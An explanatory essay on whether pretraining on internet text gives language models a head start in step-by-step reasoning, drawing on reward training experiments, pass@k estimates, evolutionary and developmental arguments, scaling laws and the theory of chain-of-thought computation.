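# Does pretraining on internet text give language models a head start in deliberate reasoning?

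## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that write text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Developers train the models in stages. In the first and broadest stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Most models then go through further training, which now usually includes rewards for correct answers. The resulting models can solve problems in mathematics, programming and science by working through them step by step. Researchers disagree about how much of that ability comes from pretraining and how much from the later training.

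A school algebra problem illustrates the dispute. The expression $10x^2 - x - 24$ equals $(Ax - 8)(Bx + 3)$ for some integers $A$ and $B$, and the task is to find $AB + B$. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to DeepSeek-Math-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Before any reward training, when prompted to reason step by step, the model expanded the brackets correctly but then took $A$ to be 10 and $B$ to be 4, and answered 44. Multiplying out with those values gives $40x^2 - 2x - 24$, so one line of checking would have exposed the mistake. After reward training, the model proposed two pairs of values, multiplied each pair back out, kept $A = 5$ and $B = 2$, and correctly answered 12. It could have rejected the other pair immediately because the values were fractions, and it made an error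 when multiplying them out.

Zeng and colleagues report no scores for a model that must answer the same problem immediately, without writing out any working. The nearest thing to a three-way comparison comes from *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tested a three-billion-parameter model from Llama, Meta's open model family, on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. A version tuned to answer without steps solved 14.4% of the problems, the starting model 17.1%, and the model after reward training 42.1%. The starting model may already have had some training in following instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of pretraining. They do suggest that space to write out working helps a model little if it uses that space badly.

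### How the models learn

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training procedure lowers the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative log-probability of each true token given everything before it. Suppose the text so far reads "Seven eights" and the next three tokens are "make", "fifty" and "-six", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223, and their mean is 0.768. On held-out text, meaning text kept out of training, this average is the pretraining loss. Its exponential is the perplexity (here about 2.15), so the loss also goes by the name log-perplexity.

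Two features of the formula matter for the dispute. First, it weights every token equally, so doubling the probability of "make" lowers the loss as much as doubling that of "fifty", though only "fifty" has to do with multiplication. Second, the target is whatever the text contains, so if the author had written "fifty-four", training would have pushed the model towards that error.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Many developers add mid-training, which uses the same loss on a smaller, selected body of text, often rich in mathematics and code. Everything after that is post-training, whether the model imitates example answers or learns from rewards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss describes only the raw pretrained model and does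 not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These stages are not always distinct in practice. Zeng and colleagues found that base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family already followed instructions and reflected on their own work, which they attribute to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining. Base models trained on so much synthetic text are poor evidence of what ordinary internet text teaches.

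The kind of post-training most at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model samples solutions and earns a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem the model writes eight solutions, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference. A match earns 1 and a miss earns 0, with a small bonus for using the requested format. The procedure then standardises the rewards within the group of eight,

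$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)},$$

and changes the parameters so that the tokens of above-average solutions become more probable and those of below-average solutions less so. Leaving the bonus aside, if two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Then the model writes new solutions and the loop repeats.

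The individual lines of a solution get no reward of their own. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalises this by treating each token as an action, setting the reward to zero until the last token, and maximising the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)]$ of the whole response $y$ to a problem $x$. In the plain version of the method, every token of a correct solution is therefore reinforced equally. If the algebra solution above had come up during training, its right answer would have reinforced the botched multiplication as much as the useful check.

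The loop also needs correct solutions to reinforce. When all eight solutions in a group are wrong, they all receive the same reward, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. This may have happened in a small experiment reported in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026). A model with 135 million parameters solved 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems before RLVR, 21 after a first run and 16 after a longer one. If the initial success rate were the same on every problem, about 86% of groups of eight would contain no correct solution. The paper presents the shortage of rewards only as a hypothesis, since poor settings or errors in extracting the answers could also explain the decline.

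### Counting successes over many attempts

A model that fails a problem once may still solve it on the tenth try, and much of the evidence depends on telling these cases apart. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n$ samples for a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

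$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong.

If 200 samples contain one correct solution and $k$ is 100, half of all possible selections of 100 include the correct one, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5, although pass@1 is only 0.005. Putting the observed success rate into $1 - (1 - p)^k$ instead gives 0.394. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. Their own formula is right on average but can be very noisy on a single hard problem, because one fewer success in this example would drop the estimate from 0.5 to zero.

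Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Such gaps are the reason to distinguish elicitation, which means making a model reliably show an ability it already has, from giving it a new ability. Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, though. Chen and colleagues' unit tests run the whole program, but a check on a final answer accepts lucky guesses. A model that guesses small whole numbers will eventually give the correct answer to the algebra problem, 12.

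### What counts as deliberate reasoning

From here on, deliberate reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that can be checked, revised or abandoned. The steps a model writes out before its answer are its chain of thought. The definition of deliberate reasoning covers behaviour a reader can observe, such as breaking a problem into parts, testing an intermediate result, going back after finding an error, or trying another route. The trained model's solution to the algebra problem meets this definition, but the base model's barely does, because it never returned to any of its steps.

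Zeng and colleagues made a similar definition measurable by having GPT-4o read solutions and label four behaviours: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and enumerating cases. Two simpler measures, word counts and response length, were misleading. Counts of words such as "wait" and "recheck" in DeepSeek-Math's output stayed low and nearly flat through training, while the labelled behaviours clearly increased. Some of the long responses from another model, Mistral-7B, were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

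A behavioural definition doesn't specify how a model reached its answer. Pan and colleagues cite studies that found contradictions and factual errors in chains of thought, and others suggesting that models often combine rules of thumb when they appear to be deducing. A correct answer after a tidy set of steps is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Stronger tests change the problem or interfere with the steps, then check whether the answer changes accordingly.

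Psychologists call slow, effortful thought "System 2" and fast, automatic thought "System 1". Writers on AI often borrow the "System 2" label for models that work step by step. The label describes only an outward likeness, so we can't infer from it which training stage produced the behaviour or whether the underlying mechanism resembles a person's.

### Two positions

One view is that learning to predict text at scale builds broad ability, which a little further training then redirects. Being able to do algebra helps a model predict the last line of a worked solution, as being able to find the fault in a proof helps it predict a reviewer's reply. A large enough body of text contains tasks like these in every subject people write about, so on this view a model trained to lower its prediction loss will eventually acquire the skills that lower it. Reasoning would then be one of many skills that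 a base model has but doesn't use reliably. The small size of some post-training runs fits this view well. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 28.4% to 78.5% on GSM8K after RLVR on roughly 8,000 easy problems, and it is hard to believe that it learned arithmetic from those. Part of the gain may not reflect better mathematics, since base models often failed to stop after answering or ran on into irrelevant text.

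Others reply that prediction rewards plausible text, which on hard problems can be badly reasoned. Published writing mostly records conclusions and leaves out discarded drafts and dead ends, so a model trained on it sees far more examples of the results of deliberation than of the process. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model can reach quite a low loss while failing on the few that an argument depends on. Proponents of this view also argue that reasoning evolved late and slowly, which suggests that it is hard to learn and needs a training signal that favors good reasoning, separate from next-token prediction on found text.

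Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the first position in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), describing prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit capabilities that pretraining has already created. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is closer to the second. The news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that scaling up language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. His objection is broader than the one above, because he wants a different kind of model as well as different training. People inside the leading companies also differ in how they describe the stages. Pachocki writes that reinforcement learning "elicits" capabilities, while Kaplan writes that it "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. This difference in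 wording is weak evidence that they disagree, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

### Three questions

Much of the argument runs together three claims that could be true or false independently.

The best evidence that pretraining is sufficient would be a base model that, given only a prompt, reliably solves unfamiliar problems in checked steps. A high pass@k at modest $k$ would support the weaker claim that the ability is present but unreliable. Evidence against sufficiency would be a class of new problems that the base model never solves in a great many attempts but its RLVR-trained version solves regularly. A rise in capability with no fall in pretraining loss is harder to interpret, because post-training could produce it by eliciting abilities the base model already has. For example, according to Kaplan's figures, as given in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应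 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have about the same pretraining loss but differ by some 15 points on a capability index. This comparison shows that post-training matters a great deal, but not what it does.

A single system that learned to reason in a general way from rewards or artificial data, without ever training on found text, would show that pretraining on internet text is not necessary. Evidence that it is necessary can only build up gradually, as serious attempts to create such a system fail. The failure of RLVR on the 135-million-parameter model is only partial evidence, because it suggests that reward training needs some competence to start from but doesn't show where that competence must come from.

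Pretraining may reduce the amount of data and computing that later training needs. Researchers can test this by giving the same post-training to models with different pretraining and comparing how much each needs to reach the same level. Codex is an early example of the difference between learning faster and ending up better, though its second stage was more next-token prediction, on code, without rewards. Chen and colleagues expected a model that started from GPT-3's pretraining to end up better than one trained from scratch. On that task, with so much code to learn from, they saw no such improvement, but the pretrained models reached the same level faster.

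Pretraining could reduce the further training needed by far more when the model learns from rewards. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A thousand-token solution provides a thousand targets for next-token prediction, but checking its final answer gives only one result, right or wrong. If the estimate is even roughly correct, abilities that pretraining doesn't supply will take a lot of training to add afterwards, so those it does supply are valuable. Evidence against the claim that pretraining makes reasoning easier to learn would be a case where the pretrained model still needed about as much reward training as one with little or no pretraining, or where some other, smaller preparation gave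 the same head start.

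## What human evolution suggests about how hard reasoning is to learn

The case for a separate training signal often begins with natural history. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Animals could see, move and learn well for hundreds of millions of years before any species reasoned the way people do.
2. When a search takes a very long time to find something, that is evidence that the thing is hard to find.
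3. So reasoning is harder to find than perception and action.
4. Training on a general objective picks up easy abilities first, and may never reach hard ones unless something rewards them specifically.
5. So next-token prediction may produce counterparts of the older abilities, such as fast recognition of familiar patterns, without producing deliberate reasoning.

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and suggests that they were roughly as intelligent as a shark. The neocortex, which seems to produce much of human intelligence, had its basic organisation by the time of the first placental mammals, about 100 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the last common ancestor of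 humans and chimpanzees at 6 million years ago, so the two lines have been separate for just over 1% of the history of vertebrates. None of these writers is a palaeontologist and the dates are second-hand, but few people dispute them, and the argument would still hold if any of them were wrong by a factor of two.

A version of this conclusion has serious backing today. According to Transformer, researchers who doubt that scaling is enough are convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. Several of them have left leading AI companies to look for it.

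### One timeline, two conclusions

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. In a passage that Zador quotes, he describes reasoning as a thin veneer over a billion years of sensory and motor knowledge. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec considered it "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". He had in mind a pattern that researchers now call Moravec's paradox: arithmetic and chess, which people find hard, proved easy to program, while walking and grasping, which toddlers can do, proved very hard.

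The objection is based on the hundreds of millions of years between the first capable animals and the first reasoners, while Moravec considers only the last part of that period, when an animal that already had good senses, good motor control and a large brain came to think abstractly. Without a further premise, neither interval is evidence about how hard reasoning is to learn.

The objection assumes that natural selection favoured reasoning the whole time. Suppose instead that selection favours it for a fraction $f$ of the time, and that during those periods a lineage evolves it at a rate of $\lambda$ times per million years. The expected wait is then about $1/(f\lambda)$ million years. Dates alone can't distinguish a very hard problem under constant selection ($f = 1$, $\lambda = 0.002$) from one a hundred times easier that was under selection only 1% of the time ($f = 0.01$, $\lambda =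 0.2$), because both give an expected wait of 500 million years.

Moravec's side is right only if evolution had little left to build by the last six million years. There is decent support for this. Six million years is about 240,000 generations of 25 years each, which is not long for evolving a new kind of brain, and Zador finds no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's. Slow thought may largely consist of quick judgements strung together and held in memory, in which case it relies mostly on older brain mechanisms. Zador concludes that language and reason may be relatively easy to achieve if the neural foundation is solid.

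Moravec held that reasoning works only because older sensory and motor knowledge supports it, and a language model has neither a body nor that evolutionary history. His argument therefore gives grounds for optimism about pretraining only if text is a good enough substitute for that knowledge. Formal procedures may not need such a substitute. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation to ripples on a turbulent pool, which people can produce only by concentrating hard, and suggests that a shallow pan would work better. But deliberate reasoning also involves choosing which steps to try, and the shallow pan is a less convincing model for that.

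Machines' progress since then fits Moravec's ordering better than the objection's. In 2019 Zador wrote that nobody knew how to build a machine that could load a dishwasher, and that neural networks trailed a four-year-old in language and reasoning. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, pointed to a language model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Robots have improved far less. Patel writes in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach them complex, open-ended tasks. This order of events counts against the claim that reasoning is harder to learn than perception and action. It doesn't show which training stage produced the mathematical ability, because today's strongest mathematical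 models have usually had reward training as well as pretraining.

Language is another problem for the objection. Zador groups it with reason among the recent, distinctively human abilities. If a general objective failed to teach abilities because they evolved late, next-token prediction should have failed to teach fluent language too, and it plainly didn't. A defender can fairly reply that text is full of finished examples of language but has few examples of reasoning in progress. But that reply relies on what text contains and no longer on when reasoning evolved.

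### Other reasons for a late arrival

Reasoning may have evolved late because its benefits rarely outweighed its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often requires more energy and delays maturity, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from what it learns. Much of natural selection also acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving in response.

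In *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), an interview with the former OpenAI researcher, Patel relays a related argument from Carl Shulman and the essayist Gwern. Birds may have a brain design that would scale well, but a bird with a much heavier brain couldn't fly. Early humans had hands, which made learning to use tools worthwhile, and they found ways to do some of their digestion outside the body, which left more energy for the brain. Gwern adds that the conditions that favor learning are narrow. If a skill matters a great deal and never changes, evolution can build it in, and if it matters too little, no animal benefits from learning it. Karpathy agrees and suggests that rapidly changing environments make it worth having a brain that can work things out during a lifetime.

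If few environments rewarded reasoning, the fact that it evolved late is poor evidence that it is hard to learn. But reasoning then looks like an ability that appears only under particular pressure, as proponents of a separate training signal claim. Whether next-token prediction applies that pressure depends on how often good reasoning helps to predict ordinary text, which we can't learn from the evolution of brains.

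There is also a selection effect, because only an intelligent species can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence arises on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Even then, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. So the fact that reasoning evolved on Earth is by itself weak evidence, or on some views no evidence, that it was likely to evolve.

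The effect also distorts the dates, as Shulman and Bostrom show with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Each person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. When someone succeeds, the two easy locks typically take about as long as expected, but the three hard ones each take roughly a quarter to a third of an hour. If one of the hard locks had an expected time of a million years, its time in the successful runs would be just the same.

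In evolution, a hard step is one that would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. We can infer almost nothing about how hard such a step was from how long it took on Earth, so the long wait for reasoning isn't a measure of how improbable it was. The short time since the chimpanzee split doesn't show that reasoning was easy to evolve either, because the wait for a lucky change may have begun long before the split.

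The same model does limit how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of completing $n$ of them by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$, so if $n$ is large, intelligence should appear near the end of a planet's habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, only $(4.5/5.6)^7$, or just over 21%, of the planets that evolve intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step falls in the 6 million years since the chimpanzee split. If there were seven in all and the last was recent, the chance that a second fell in so short a span is under 1%. A long series of hard steps between ape and human is therefore very unlikely, but a single one would be enough for the objection to hold.

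Evidence from other animals is less open to this distortion, since human observers would exist whether or not crows were clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, which separately evolved complex learning and tool use. A crow named Betty, for example, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a food bucket out of a tube. Because such abilities evolved more than once, they are unlikely to be extremely hard to evolve once a nervous system exists.

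No other living species reasons at a human level, though. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily, it is a hard step up from the intelligence of a crow or a chimpanzee, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell which is right from the absence of other such species, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following.

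Any conclusion about how hard intelligence was to evolve depends partly on an unsettled philosophical question about how to reason from one's own existence. One proposed rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Under this rule, it is very improbable that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the biology. Under the main alternative, Shulman and Bostrom find only moderate support for the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

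### What people learn from each other

Another explanation for the late arrival of reasoning is that it first required language and culture. Patel summarises a version of this argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Humans seem to have had their present mental architecture 60,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. In between, people were developing ways to accumulate knowledge across generations. Language models skip that stage because they train on the accumulated record. Karpathy only partly agreed, because models lack a culture of their own, such as books that one model writes for others.

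If Pope is right, people teach each other some of what passes for evolved reasoning ability. Studies of adults who never went to school give this some support. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria put syllogisms to villagers in Central Asia. One went roughly as follows: in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white; Novaya Zemlya is in the far north; what colour are the bears there? Many unschooled villagers declined to answer, because they had never been there and would speak only of what they had seen. People with even a little schooling usually drew the conclusion. Luria's groups also differed in other ways, including their work and their contact with officials, so he couldn't isolate the cause.

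In Liberia in the 1970s, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people, some of whom learn the Vai script outside school. This allowed them to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) reports that schooling improved how people handled syllogisms and explained their answers, but knowing the Vai script did not.

Neither study shows that unschooled people can't reason. A villager who won't guess about bears he has never seen is applying a sensible rule about evidence. Scribner found that people who took the premises as given nearly always drew the right conclusion. Schooling seems to teach people to reason from stated premises, whatever they believe, more than it teaches inference itself. In a language model, this would be closer to eliciting an existing ability than to teaching a new one.

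The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children acquire distinctively human ways of thinking, such as imitation and the understanding of other minds, largely from social experience, much as they learn to read. On her account, genes contribute smaller changes, for example to temperament, attention and general learning. She does not examine deliberate reasoning in detail, so applying her account to it is an extrapolation.

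Evolution had no examples of reasoning to copy, and neither did the first people who reasoned from stated premises. A language model sees a great many worked solutions in pretraining. Examples can make a skill much faster to learn than it was to discover. Patel gives a parallel from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one could work out alone how to find, kill and safely eat a seal in the Arctic. People developed the method over many generations, but the young could learn it in part of a childhood by watching their elders.

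The usual objection is that learners such as the seal hunters can copy every step without knowing the reason for any of them, and may then be stuck when conditions change. Text mostly records results, so it has a similar weakness, which theorists have tried to describe formally.

This reply is weaker for textbooks, online discussions and corrected homework, where people do show their working and point out each other's mistakes. But pupils also try exercises and teachers mark them, so the evidence from schooling fits learning from both examples and feedback at least as well as it fits learning from prediction alone.

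### Is pretraining more like evolution or like a childhood?

Karpathy told Patel that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution". A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has built in most of what it needs. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents instead, which gives the models a starting point for reinforcement learning. His view comes partly from working on an early attempt at OpenAI to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He says the rewards were too sparse for an agent without a language model's representations to learn anything.

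Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Zador gives the arithmetic behind this. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most $6 \times 10^9$ bits, or under one gigabyte. A brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits. A full wiring diagram would therefore need about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Evolution can therefore pass on only rules for growing a brain, while a pretrained model passes all its parameters to the next stage of training.

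Karpathy accepts that the genome must involve some drastic compression, and he says pretraining does two things. It gives a model facts, and it develops internal procedures for solving problems and for learning from context. His comparison with evolution works for the procedures. He suspects that the facts hold models back because models rely on them too much, and he would like to remove many of them. Nobody in the interview offers a way to measure how much each part contributes to a base model's success on a reasoning problem, although the split matters a great deal.

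In Zador's more careful comparison, animals have two nested processes, evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime, and training an artificial network has to do the work of both. He also describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. By that description, although pretraining comes first, as evolution does, evolution is more like RLVR because it scores whole outcomes and doesn't supply the correct next move.

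Sutton also rejects the comparison with childhood. He told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals, and that formal schooling is an exception on which nobody should base a theory. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language a "small veneer" on top. Moravec used almost the same image, but Sutton uses it to argue that developers were wrong to start with language. Zador's dates fit the idea that the abilities we share with other animals were the slow part to evolve, since about 400 million years separate the first vertebrates from the first placental mammals, the group that includes squirrels.

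Sutton also denies that imitation can give a model useful prior knowledge. He argues that prior knowledge is an initial guess about the truth, and that a system that only predicts what people would write has no goal and so no standard of truth to guess at. This is somewhat persuasive as a description of pretraining alone, but much less so for problems with checkable answers. Sutton himself allowed that mathematics is different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. RLVR supplies the standard he says is missing. With that standard, anyone can measure whether pretraining made right answers more likely, by counting correct solutions before the reward training begins. Sutton still gives language models some credit, putting them at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though no one could test that figure.

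### Two hundred million words

Pretraining uses far more language than a person encounters growing up. *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times.

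One of three explanations Patel considers for the data gap between humans and language models is that evolution did the pretraining for humans. He answers, as Zador would, that the genome is too small to store the result. Another is that people also take in sights and sounds. Counting those might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrink the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. But blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so it can't explain the gap.

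The last explanation is size, since the brain has many more connections than a model has parameters and larger models need less data. Patel tests it with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, which gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

For a fixed computing budget, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ equals $\beta B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model would remove the $A/N^{\alpha}$ term, so it could reach the same loss with the data reduced by a factor of $(1 + \beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$. With the published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. It would reduce the smaller gap of 50,000 to nearly 6,000. The calculation extends the law far beyond the models that the researchers fitted it to, but only a very large error would close the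 gap.

It is less clear what the gap implies about reasoning. The token counts cover everything a model learns, including dozens of languages and specialist subjects that no single person studies, so they overstate what reasoning alone requires. Patel makes a better argument about what happens after pretraining. A pretrained model still needs huge numbers of examples and practice tasks to learn each new skill, while a person who has finished school can learn another programming language with far fewer. Evolution can't explain that difference, because pretraining has already given the model its equivalent of evolution. If Patel is right, pretraining gives a model a head start in solving problems but nothing like a person's ability to learn new skills.

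### What the analogy can establish

Evolution shows that reasoning can arise without a library of text to imitate, so text is not necessary in principle. But this is little evidence about whether doing without it is practical. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the relevant nervous systems over a billion years of evolution would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second if the simulation had to finish in one year. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do about $10^{16}$. They expect cleverer methods to greatly reduce the computation needed, perhaps by 5 or 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good way to tell which.

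Human children can learn to reason well from a tiny fraction of the data that language models use, so reasoning does not inherently require that much data. But comparisons with humans and other animals cannot establish whether pretraining is sufficient, because no animal has learned by predicting text. The answer depends on what the prediction loss rewards and what base models can do.

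## What theory says next-token prediction can teach

Reasoning can lower the prediction loss, because some tokens are hard to predict without it. Suppose a text reads: "A tank holds 240 litres. It leaks 15 litres an hour for six hours, and then someone adds half as much as is left. It now holds". The next number is 225. If a model predicts only that the number has three digits, spreading its probability evenly over the 900 candidates, its loss on that number is $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$. A model that calculates that 150 litres are left and adds 75 has almost no loss there.

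This lowers the loss only slightly, though, because the loss is an average over all tokens. In a 1,000-token document it falls by 0.0068, as much as if the model made every token 0.7% more probable.

The amount of reasoning needed to predict a token also depends on the text before it. If that text includes "240 − 90 = 150", the model only has to add 75 to 150. Text that shows full working therefore teaches small steps one at a time, but when the text gives only the result, the model has to do all the steps to predict a single token.

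A good enough next-token predictor could in principle reproduce any distribution over texts, including texts full of careful argument, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept this argument but point out that it concerns only what a predictor can represent and leaves open whether training will find such a predictor.

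### Why intermediate steps help

Working through steps gives a model no new facts, so it isn't obvious why it helps. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the way documents cluster by topic. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France seldom describes the capital's climate. A model trained on such pages predicts well within each topic and poorly across topics. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris and then describes the climate of Paris, each prediction stays within a single topic.

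Let $A$ be something known, $C$ something unknown, and $B$ a link that carries all of $A$'s influence on $C$. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose $B$ is true 90% of the time when $A$ is, and $C$ is true 90% of the time when $B$ is true and 10% of the time when $B$ is false. The true probability of $C$ given $A$ is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A model that has never seen $A$ and $C$ together may have no better guess than 0.5. Even if it has learned the links badly, using 0.7 for 0.9 and 0.3 for 0.1, going through $B$ gives 0.58, which is closer to the truth. Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version of this result for chains of variables when the training data show only neighbouring variables together.

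They also tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. The training text came from ten artificial networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each sample listed the values of a few variables from one neighbourhood of the network, and certain pairs never appeared together. The researchers then gave a model the value of one variable from such a pair and asked for the probability of the other, either immediately or after the model had written out values for other variables it chose.

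Writing out other variables as intermediate steps made the estimates much more accurate, but only when the training samples were local, meaning that they grouped variables that influenced each other. The steps helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables. Models whose samples followed the neighbourhoods of a different network gave poor estimates with or without the steps. With local samples and intermediate steps, a model came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model without steps needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though its samples showed nearly all the variables, including the test pairs.

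These models produced useful steps without being rewarded for them, so next-token prediction can teach such steps on its own. But the steps fall short of deliberate reasoning, because the models listed variables until they reached the one in question and never went back to check a value. The researchers averaged ten such runs for each estimate. For the result to carry over to language models, internet text also has to be local in the right way. It probably is for facts about cities, but it is harder to say what the neighbourhoods would be in a long proof.

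### A fixed amount of work per token

The way the models compute gives another reason for writing steps down. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer handles all positions in parallel but needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore sets the longest sequence of dependent operations the model can do before the next token, however hard the problem is. Once the model writes a token, it can read that token back in at the bottom of the stack, so 500 written tokens give it 500 further passes.

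Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much these passes add for an input of $n$ tokens. They start from earlier work showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems at any input length, using a reasonable number of simple gates, some of which take majority votes.

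| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | Adding two numbers |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need very little memory | No known reasoning problem where so short a chain helps |
| About $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can | Following five cups through a long series of swaps |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Solving a system of linear equations |

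Tracking the cups is a good example of inherently serial work, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. A transformer that answers immediately can't track them through arbitrarily many swaps unless two complexity classes that most experts believe are different are in fact the same. Merrill and Sabharwal also credit Feng and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve otherwise.

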